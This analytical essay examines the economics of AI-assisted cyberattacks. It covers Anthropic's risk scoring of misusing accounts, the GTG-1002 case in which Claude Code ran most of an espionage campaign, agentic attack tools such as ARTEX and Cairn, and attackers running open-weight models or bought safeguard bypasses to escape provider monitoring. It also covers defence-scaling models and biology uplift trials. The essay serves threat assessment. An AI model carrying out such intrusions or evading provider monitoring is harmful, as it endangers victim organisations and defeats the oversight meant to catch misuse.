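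Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Murray and colleagues instead multiply the factors in their estimates of expected harm.

Adding rather than multiplying helps people find accounts to investigate. If someone has written working malware but has no known victim, multiplying by an impact of zero would give a score of zero, while adding would still give a substantial score. But the scores do not measure expected harm. An account that scores 80 is not necessarily expected to do twice as much damage as one that scores 40, and Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

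The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people run more sophisticated operations, though they accept that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could explain a good part of the rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. There were about 0.50 such accounts for each low-risk one in the first period (33.5 ÷ 66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1 ÷ 43.9). If users had not changed at all, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months.

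Anthropic designed the score, and some of the findings depend on that design. For example, the 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call this activity the strongest marker of a high-risk user. But they also explain that it carries one of the highest weights in the scoring, so at least part of the relationship results from how the score is calculated.

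#### Skill and risk

The researchers took more care to avoid this problem with technical skill, which they removed from the score before comparing skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so skill explained only about 8% of the variation in the rest (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

The number of techniques a user tried was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The median user sought help with 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier.

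These results count against any threat model that treats unskilled users of AI as harmless. They are less informative about how skill and risk are related among all attackers, because everyone in the sample had been caught. If Anthropic notices some accounts because the user is plainly an expert and others because the requests are plainly dangerous, the sample would include experts with modest requests and novices with dangerous ones, but not novices with modest requests. Skill and risk would then look less closely related than they are. The most skilled users may also be better at hiding what they are doing.

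### A state espionage group and an extortionist

The highest-scoring user in Anthropic's analysis was an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic described the case in November 2025. The group attacked about 30 organisations around the world and broke into a few of them. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source security-testing tools, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and chose which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

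Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Guru and colleagues still gave the group the maximum score of 100.

The group's techniques would not have shown how dangerous it was. It used 30, and several low-risk users in the sample tried more. Guru and colleagues think the group was more dangerous because of the software it built around the model, which let Claude move from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions. This skilled group thus spent its effort on automating familiar techniques and had little need to invent new ones.

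Anthropic warned at the time that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially carry out similar large-scale attacks (MSSP Alert, 2025). A case the company had published in August 2025 offers some support for this. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into the networks, decide which data to steal, set the size of the demands and write the ransom notes.

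The extortionist had far fewer people and resources than a state espionage group, but Anthropic called the person a sophisticated cybercriminal. The case is therefore better evidence that AI increases how many victims a small operation can attack than that it turns novices into experts. It also shows how AI can help with the work on each victim that Herley thought would hold back targeted attackers. Claude did much of the work of reading through each victim's finances to choose a ransom.

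### Google's reports from 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group investigates attackers and watches for misuse of the company's AI model, Gemini. Its 2026 reports describe a fairly quick change. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had used AI in late 2025 to research victims, deceive people and write malware more productively.

In May the group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use it on a wide scale, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack. In the records that Allodi and colleagues studied, mass attackers preferred old exploits because new ones were expensive. One attacker's plan does not overturn that pattern, but their model predicts this behavior if AI makes new exploits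 cheaper.

#### An attack in under six hours

The September report describes a thief, probably after money, who had already broken into an organisation's cloud account. From there, the thief took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Mitchell writes that the AI system scanned for targets, fixed its own technical problems and changed network addresses with little human help. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the campaign compromised thousands of login details belonging to other organisations and people.

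Stealing passwords in bulk is an old crime, and the AI seems mainly to have made it faster and less laborious. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* draws the same conclusion from the report as a whole, that attackers were putting less human effort into existing techniques. Google had also found an AI-assisted system that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. But as of September, Google had not seen AI exploit a zero-day in a live target entirely on its own.

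State groups were also experimenting with AI. One espionage group linked to China tried to use Gemini to design an automated system for testing and attacking networks. Another asked several models to write exploits and phishing messages and to correct errors in its code. AI had made operators of influence campaigns more productive at translation and writing, but Google saw no major advance.

Attackers still have to get access to AI, which is not free. Mitchell reports that the average price of stolen accounts with AI services more than doubled in 2026. One intruder used a leaked access key to run AI services in a victim's cloud account, then asked for more computing power at the victim's expense. Criminals evidently care what AI costs them, as one would expect from Herley's argument. The trade in stolen accounts also makes company records harder to interpret, because one attacker may use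 many accounts and the person who opened an account may be a victim.

#### The first fully automated attack

By the end of October, Google had published advice in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) on defending against intruders who use AI agents designed for security testing. Two weeks later, Google reported what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Such tools succeed on their own, but they favor speed over stealth and leave obvious traces.

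A noisy attack may suit a thief who needs only a few hours to steal passwords, but it would be much less useful to a spy who wants to read an organisation's messages for years. If AI attacks remain noisy, the first attackers to rely on full automation will probably be those who do not mind being discovered afterwards. Investigators will also find noisy attacks more easily than quiet ones, so the reported cases may make AI attacks look noisier than they are on average.

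#### Attackers outside a company's view

Google suspects that UNC6508, an alleged Chinese group that has spent years attacking academic, medical and military research institutions, ran open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without going through its developer. According to SiliconANGLE, running the models this way would have kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial AI services.

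This activity would not have appeared in Anthropic's account records or Google's Gemini records. Google's investigators also respond to break-ins, so they may find AI tools on a victim's machines, but only if someone notices the break-in. A group that runs a model on its own computers and erases its traces could stay out of both the AI companies' usage records and the findings of break-in investigations.

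Stronger safeguards could make this problem worse. If a company bans more accounts and then sees fewer skilled attackers, those attackers may have given up or switched to a model the company cannot monitor. The company's records would look the same in either case.

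## Whether AI makes skilled, targeted attacks cheap

Herley's reasons for ignoring most targeted attacks depend on those attacks taking human effort. An attacker who spends an hour on each victim can reach few people and has to choose them well. AI can now do much of that work, so the question is what else attackers still have to spend time or money on.

### What happens when an attempt costs $1

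Suppose a successful attack earns $2,000 and each attempt costs $100. The attacker breaks even with 1 success in 20 attempts. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, the attacker breaks even with 1 success in 2,000.

An attacker can be far less selective when each attempt costs less. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target. By Herley's shortcut, at $100 an attempt the attacker needs signs that are 500 times more common among viable targets than among everyone else, but at $1 the signs need to be only 5 times more common. A sign as simple as a person's job might be enough. Below 20 cents the attacker needs no signs, because attacking people at random brings in an average of 20 cents each ($2,000 ÷ 10,000).

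The number of victims grows more slowly than the cost falls. The table applies the model in Herley's Nigerian scam paper to a million people, of whom 100 are viable. As before, the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 95% of the time when shown one of each.

| Profit from a success, compared with the cost of an attempt | Viable people attacked | Other people attacked |
|---|---|---|
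| 20 times | About 7 | About 60 |
| 2,000 times | About 68 | About 32,000 |

A hundredfold fall in cost therefore gives the attacker about ten times as many victims and about 500 times as many failures. Each failure costs little but gives somebody a chance to notice the attack and warn others.

The calculation also assumes that AI can replace nearly everything the attacker pays for. If $40 of the original $100 paid for something AI cannot supply, such as new website addresses, each attempt would still cost at least $40. The attacker would then need 1 success in 50 attempts, and would have to identify targets by signs that are 200 times more common among viable targets than among others.

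### Emails written by AI

Researchers can measure one part of a targeted attack by testing personalised phishing emails on people. Galili, in *AI isn’t creating super-hackers. It’s scaling less-skilled attackers*, describes a 2024 trial in which fully automated AI emails did as well as emails by human experts. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, attributes the same finding for Claude 3.5 to Heiding and colleagues. Puri adds that several fairly small models that anyone can download have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a popular ranking of chatbots.

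So AI could already replace the expert writer in 2024. Whether that was worth paying for depended on the crime. In the spam campaign Herley analysed, personalising an email would have been worth only about 0.003 cents.

According to Puri, OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens (the chunks of text that AI models process) for GPT-4's output in early 2023, and later charged about a fifteenth as much for a comparable model. An email of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, would have cost 2.4 cents at first and 0.16 cents later. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times what the improvement was worth to the spammer. The price would have to fall to about 14 cents per million tokens for the spammer to break even, and that would leave no money for researching the recipients.

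Either price is negligible to a criminal who hopes to divert a company's $50,000 payment. AI therefore made personalised emails affordable first for crimes with large rewards, which already suited targeted attackers.

### Phishing after 2022

If writing had been the bottleneck in phishing, attacks should have surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lukošiūtė and Swanda checked two counts. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, after which its count seemed stable into 2024.

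The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a programme that gave away domain names. Phishers need a web address to send people to, and losing this free supply had a much clearer effect than the arrival of free AI-generated text.

Puri cites a very different figure, reported by the security company SlashNext: phishing increased by 1,265% between October 2022 and September 2023, to nearly 14 times as many incidents. A security company's count can change with its customers and detection methods, and the FBI's count omits people who do not file complaints. But a fourteenfold rise across the internet should have appeared in the other two counts, so SlashNext's figure is unlikely to describe phishing as a whole.

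Galili cites a more recent and even narrower figure from the security company Huntress, which found that device-code phishing attacks from one phishing service rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The service combined subscription kits and automation with AI-written content, so AI may account for only part of the increase. The March 2026 takedown of the phishing kit Tycoon 2FA may also have sent some of its customers to other services.

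The record to 2024 is good evidence that better text alone did not produce many more attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about AI agents, which can carry out the stages of an attack that come after the email.

### What AI-run attacks cost in tests

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network for testing AI agents, designed by Folkerts and colleagues. An agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from studying the network to stealing data from a protected database. It makes five runs and can use up to 100 million tokens in each. Its score depends on how many of nine milestones it reaches.

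If tokens cost $1 per million, a full run would cost $100. At 10 cents per million, it would cost $10. An expert who took several days to do the same work would cost far more.

A high score on such a test does not necessarily mean that an attack would be profitable, because an agent can reach eight of the nine milestones without stealing the data. Five runs may also be too few to detect a profitable ability. An agent that succeeds in 1 of 20 runs on average would break even in the $100 example, but it would fail all five runs about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Scoring the milestones helps because it can reveal an agent that often comes close.

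The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested a free tool called ARTEX in November 2026, as reported in YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The centre connected ARTEX to a Chinese AI model from which someone had removed the safety restrictions. It gave the tool two targets, each on an isolated machine:

| Target | Time | Cost of AI processing |
|---|---|---|
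| A server running a two-month-old version of GitLab, which organisations use to store their source code | About 35 minutes | About €2 |
| A training website with deliberate flaws | About 1 minute | Less than €0.20 |

The GitLab version had publicly known flaws, but ARTEX had difficulty identifying the version, and the 35 minutes were counted only from when it had that information. The centre tested one version of the tool, with one model, on two targets, and called this set-up simple. Its figures show how cheap an attack on an out-of-date server can be, but they don't measure the cost of breaking into an organisation with several working defences.

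### Free tools and real campaigns

Criminals were using such tools before the Dutch test. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes how ARTEX and another free tool, Cairn, work. The user supplies a target and an objective, and AI agents plan the attack, look for weaknesses and try ways in. The agents share what they find and change their plan when something fails. The FBI warned that in some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

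The best cost figures come from criminals who left their control panels open on the internet. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 Cairn panels that were probably malicious. A Chinese-speaking group ran 14 of them, with over 1,100 attack projects. It seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems so it could make money from them later.

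Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers estimated this campaign cost about $5,000 and broke into more than 100 companies' websites. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, gives averages of roughly $50 and under 23 hours per break-in. If the $5,000 paid for all 1,100 projects, each cost about $4.50 and about one in eleven succeeded. The success rate per company could be higher, because several projects may have had the same target.

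The group had also automated part of its search for viable targets. One typical task listed shops in four countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and software had already confirmed that each shop accepted orders. Herley thought finding such signs of viability would be a major obstacle for targeted attackers. A program can now check some of these signs without human help, at least for online shops.

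Other campaigns needed similarly little attention from people. The security company Check Point studied one in which ARTEX's agents produced over 400,000 messages while working on 292 targets. That is about 1,370 messages per target, and each message used computing power. Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, writes that the attacker sent no instructions after the initial set-up.

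AI-assisted targeted attacks are still not scalable in Herley's sense, because attacking twice as many targets takes roughly twice as much computing. But the attacker's own effort hardly grows, and the computing may be cheap enough that its cost no longer protects most potential victims.

An attack on a well-defended target can use far more tokens. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a group linked to China that attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. In one intrusion, the group's agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, or 14 times the maximum for a run on The Last Ones. This is hundreds of times the cost of the Dutch test, but still very little for a group that expects to obtain valuable secrets or a large ransom.

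Reported success rates are also high. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers using Cairn gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted. If that rate were typical, attackers who made a few hundred dollars from each success would cover the cost of their $100 attempts, including failed ones. However, investigators may be more likely to discover campaigns that succeed, so the usual rate is probably lower.

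Some attackers avoid paying for AI. Amazon found that criminals had used ARTEX to steal login details for AI services, then used those services to run more attacks. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) reports that another campaign took AI login details from more than 30,000 exposed files. Thieves with stolen accounts can afford attacks that would lose money if they paid the normal price for AI.

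### How far behind the free models are

An AI company can ban an attacker from its service, but not from an open-weight model the attacker has downloaded. In August 2026 Check Point found that attackers still mostly misused commercial models, because these were more capable and easier to get. By November its study of ARTEX found frequent use of Chinese models, which were often cheaper. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the abilities of the best commercial ones.

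As of December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind. The gap in cyberattacks may differ from the gap on general tests, partly because developers can choose what to leave out of training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

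Removing the material therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). General skill at programming and reasoning may account for most of the rest, and Moonshot could not remove that without making the model worse at everything. Because Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, others can also try to restore what was removed by training the model further.

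Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size a model needed to reach a given score on a set of general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers sometimes tune models to do well on such tests, so the size needed for useful work may be falling more slowly.

Puri also estimated the computing power needed to repeat past scams and disinformation campaigns using models with under 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the upper estimates require. The simulation measured only computing power, and Puri accepts that models this small may not be good enough to run every campaign.

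### Costs that AI does not remove

The group that broke into 100 online shops still had to turn its access into money. NorForge saw the group preparing to do this. A break-in that costs $50 loses money until someone pays for the result. Although AI can help write messages to accomplices, it can't make a bank release a suspicious transfer.

Competition may also reduce the value of each break-in. People had copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times by the time its author withdrew it on 8 October 2026. Suppose the card data from one shop is worth $2,000 and each break-in costs $50. If 40 attackers break into the same shop and split the proceeds equally, they only break even. This is Herley's argument about the dog's-name password, and it applies best to goods that lose value when several thieves have them. It applies less to ransom demands and sabotage, which don't need a market for stolen data.

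Free tools also carry risks for their users. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in. A novice who cannot read the code has no easy way to tell which copies are safe.

Detection is a more serious obstacle for attackers who need time. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found, as Google had, that AI agents left distinctive traces. The Dutch centre reported that AI tools sometimes found creative ways around defences and then resorted to crude steps that filled the victim's records with warnings. It concluded that existing security measures still worked. Trent's account suggests that agents are already adapting, since those in the October campaign deliberately avoided machines with detection software.

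On 21 September 2026 an attacker who was probably using ARTEX broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer-run group that warns organisations about security flaws. The attacker used two previously unknown flaws in the group's helpdesk software. Monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later, but a volunteer did not look at it for another seven hours and 21 minutes. The attacker was inside for about 26 hours. A company with staff on duty overnight might have ended the attack much sooner.

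Defenders can use cheap AI too. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that uses AI to create temporary protection for Linux systems until their owners install a permanent fix, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). It does this without interrupting services, which removes one common reason for delay. But someone still has to install Shirudo, and small organisations that neglect ordinary updates may neglect it as well.

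*Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks believe AI has tipped the balance towards attackers. Palo Alto sells security products, so it benefits from such warnings. The Dutch government has less to gain, and its official assessment, *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (NCTV, 2026), finds that Dutch organisations' defences are not improving as fast as the threat is growing.

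### How attack and defence scale

A mathematical model gives some reason to think that defenders could cope with far more attacks. In the workshop paper *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) examines what happens if AI makes every attack attempt different. Most mass attacks today repeat one method, so a target that blocks one attempt usually blocks them all.

Suppose a target has n defences, and each fails against a given attempt with probability p. If they fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

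L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

A target with ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time would have about a 99.9% chance of stopping five out of five attempts. To do as well against a million attempts, it would need about 25 defences. Each tenfold increase in attempts requires fewer than three extra defences.

This result depends heavily on the defences failing independently. If one attempt in 10,000 found a way past every defence at once, such as an administrator's password that worked on every system, at least one of a million attempts would almost certainly succeed, however many defences there were.

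#### When defences only buy time

Lohn also considers defences that slow an attacker down without stopping them. If it takes a time τ to get past each defence, and defenders discover intruders at a rate λ, the chance of getting past all n defences unnoticed is

e^(−λτn)

If attackers and defenders both become ten times faster, λτ does not change, although faster attackers can make more attempts. With 15 defences and λτ equal to 1, an attacker has about a 1 in 3 million chance of getting through. If only the attackers become ten times faster, that chance rises to about 22%, and the target would need 150 defences to restore the original odds.

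During the seven-hour delay at the Dutch institute, the defender's staff could not keep up. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow attacks on purpose, by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave their systems. An attack may be slow for other reasons, such as when the attacker has to wait for an employee to open an email.

#### When attackers learn from failure

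In the most demanding version of the model, an attacker who gets past a defence can do so every time afterwards. On average, the attacker makes n(1 − p)/p failed attempts before all the defences are open. If u is the chance that any one attempt goes unnoticed, and there are A attackers, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^A

Lohn works through a case with 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders notice 5% of attempts. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is then a little over 4%. Doubling the number of attackers would raise it to about 9%, while doubling the number of defences would cut it to about 2 in 100 million.

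By the same calculation, if AI agents became stealthier and defenders noticed 2% of attempts instead of 5%, at least one attacker would almost certainly succeed. The target would need about 38 defences to get back to the original risk. Small improvements in stealth could therefore matter more than a huge increase in the number of attackers.

Many victims have far fewer than 15 independent defences. If a small online shop had three, with the other figures unchanged, a single attacker would have about a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attackers got in would be above 99%. Cheap AI attacks would then be most dangerous for small organisations, which until now were partly protected because they were not worth an expert's time.

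Lohn's model assumes that attackers do not tell one another which defences they have broken, because they would worry about defenders listening in. Free tools suggest that some people do share methods, even if they keep quiet about individual victims. The model also leaves out a benefit to defenders, since a repair prompted by one attacker may stop others who use the same flaw.

### How quickly a skilled method becomes a recipe

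In November 2025, Anthropic reported on GTG-1002, the state espionage group that automated its attacks with Claude. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) noted that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks to be 12 to 18 months away. ARTEX appeared as a free download in July 2026, about eight months after Anthropic's report. The attack on the Dutch institute followed about two months later.

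By a rough estimate, this kind of attack took eight to ten months to spread from a state group to anyone with a download link. The true interval was somewhat longer, because the state group must have built its system before Anthropic described it. ARTEX does a similar job to that system but is not a copy of it. Its known users include an established espionage group, so not all the campaigns show novices doing what only experts could do before. The Cairn panels that criminals left open to the public suggest that those users were careless, though they may still have been skilled.

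Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) found criminals discussing how to use a new AI attack tool within hours of its release, two months before Anthropic's report. That doesn't mean they attacked anyone successfully, and the models available at the time may have been too weak to make full use of the tool. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 criminals could buy platforms that included a model and a way around its safeguards.

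Withdrawing a tool has done little to limit its availability. After ARTEX's author stopped publishing the code, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing it (*‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). The security company ThreatBook discontinued the free version of another tool, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but independent copies remained, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

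To measure the delay properly, researchers would need to track methods from their first known use by a skilled group to their first successful use by someone who could not have built them. Because incident reports rarely reveal how skilled an intruder was, researchers could also run an experiment, giving novices the latest free tools and models every few months and asking them to attack a test network with defenders on duty. A control group without them would show how much difference the tools and models made.

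The most useful result would be the cost per successful attack, including failed attempts and the novices' time. If the computing for one attempt costs €2 and only 1 attempt in 50 succeeds, a break-in costs at least €100 on average. A method becomes a recipe in the economic sense when the average cost of a break-in falls below what a novice can expect to earn from it.

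## Whether a few rare attackers can do most of the harm

Cheaper attacks lead to more attempts. But most cyberattacks cost their victims little, and a few cost billions of dollars. If those few cause most of the total loss, an assessor might do better to study them than the typical attack. This depends on how uneven the losses are and on who causes the largest ones.

### How much of the loss comes from the worst attacks

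*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) defines losses as heavy-tailed when the chance of a very large loss falls more slowly than exponentially. If the chance fell exponentially, it would shrink by the same factor with each extra $1 million of loss, and enormous losses would practically never happen, whereas with a heavy tail they happen often enough to matter.

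The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that an attack costs more than x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent a sets how quickly large losses become rare. Losses ten times as large are 1,000 times rarer when a is 3, but only about 32 times rarer when a is 1.5.

If a is above 1, this gives the share of all loss that comes from the worst fraction p of attacks. Each of those attacks costs at least m × p^(−1/a), because only a fraction p of attacks exceed that figure. In a Pareto distribution, the average loss above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, and the average of all losses is a/(a − 1) times m. The worst attacks therefore cost p^(−1/a) times the overall average, and multiplying by p gives their share of the total:

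share = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Exponent a | Share of loss from the worst 1% | Share of loss from the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% |

The bottom row is the rule that 20% of cases cause 80% of the effect. If a is 1 or less, the formula no longer works because the average loss in the model is infinite. Real losses are finite, but the average of past losses would then be almost useless as a forecast, since one new attack could cause more loss than all the earlier ones combined.

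Several published estimates for cyberattacks are in this range. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) estimated an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. The result held for organisations of every type and size. At that exponent, twice as many years of breaches would expose about 2.7 times as many records. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated exponents from financial losses between 2008 and 2020, and these were also mostly below 1.

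*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reviews work that instead fits breach sizes with a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed but always has a finite average. Under that distribution, the worst 1% of attacks cause about 37% of the total loss if the natural logarithm of the loss per attack has a standard deviation of 2, and about 75% if the standard deviation is 3.

It is hard to tell which curve is right because the answer depends on the few largest losses, and a record of 1,000 incidents has only ten in its worst 1%. The tail may also differ between kinds of attack. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and proposed classifying attacks by how heavy their tails are. Published work gives good evidence that a small share of attacks causes a large share of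 recorded losses, but nobody can say with confidence whether the worst 1% cause a third of those losses or nearly all of them.

### Costly attacks do not always need skilled attackers

None of these estimates shows who carried out the worst attacks. Two famous cases point in opposite directions.

In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through company networks around the world and destroyed their data. Victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers had broken into the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program and sent out the malware as a software update, which took planning and skill. But NotPetya also spread partly through a published exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Microsoft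 had released a fix for the flaw three months earlier.

In May 2021 criminals using a ransomware service called DarkSide broke into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told US senators that the intruders had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for five days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

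Colonial's intruders needed a stolen password and rented software, and their attack was serious because of whom they hit. An AI developer who worried only about help with advanced attacks would overlook a case like this. But testing a model only with amateurs would not show whether it could help a team get into a software supplier unnoticed, as NotPetya's makers did.

If the damage per attack has a heavy enough tail, amateurs can even cause more of the largest losses than experts do. Suppose that amateurs launch 1,000 attacks for every one by experts, that an expert attack typically does 100 times as much damage, and that the damage from both groups follows Pareto distributions with the same exponent, a. An expert attack is then 100^a times as likely as an amateur one to exceed any very large loss. If a is 3, experts cause 1,000 times as many of the largest losses as amateurs do. If a is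 1.5, the two groups cause equal numbers. If a is 1.16, amateurs cause nearly five times as many, because with a tail this heavy the number of attacks matters more than the typical damage.

This calculation assumes that nothing limits the damage an amateur can do. The Colonial case suggests that the limit is high when the victim runs something essential and will shut it down as a precaution. The limit is probably much lower for physically sabotaging a particular machine, because the attacker has to understand the equipment.

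### Why Aum Shinrikyo's money was not enough

The largest imaginable losses from misuse of AI are probably biological. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker with an engineered virus might kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. At the roughly $8 million per death that Righetti's figures imply, the damage would be about $20 trillion, or 2,000 times that of NotPetya. Even an attack with a very small chance of success could therefore do more expected harm than a great many cyberattacks.

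The best-known group to have tried is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive known outside a state. Aum released biological agents several times in the early 1990s but is not known to have killed anyone with them. But in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

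Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, studied the cult with colleagues for several years and published the findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). At the report's launch, he explained why a lack of practical skill held back the cult's biological work more than its chemical work: growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*).

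States have struggled with biological weapons too. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's review of a book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes achieved little of military value despite enormous spending. One reason was that secrecy kept people from checking one another's work.

Aum does not fit a threat model that assumes expense and difficulty deter attackers. Bleek notes that repeated failures did not deter the cult, and a group that wants mass death may keep funding attempts until it succeeds or the police stop it. If AI could supply the practical skill that Aum lacked, the next such group might need only money and motive.

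### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models did extremely well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a written test cannot show whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

The non-profit Active Site tested this between June and August 2025 in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with the AI companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39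 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt, without instruction, five tasks that together modelled making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. On the easiest of the three, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. From all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

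Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair for a typical task but weaker for the full sequence, because so few people finished it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

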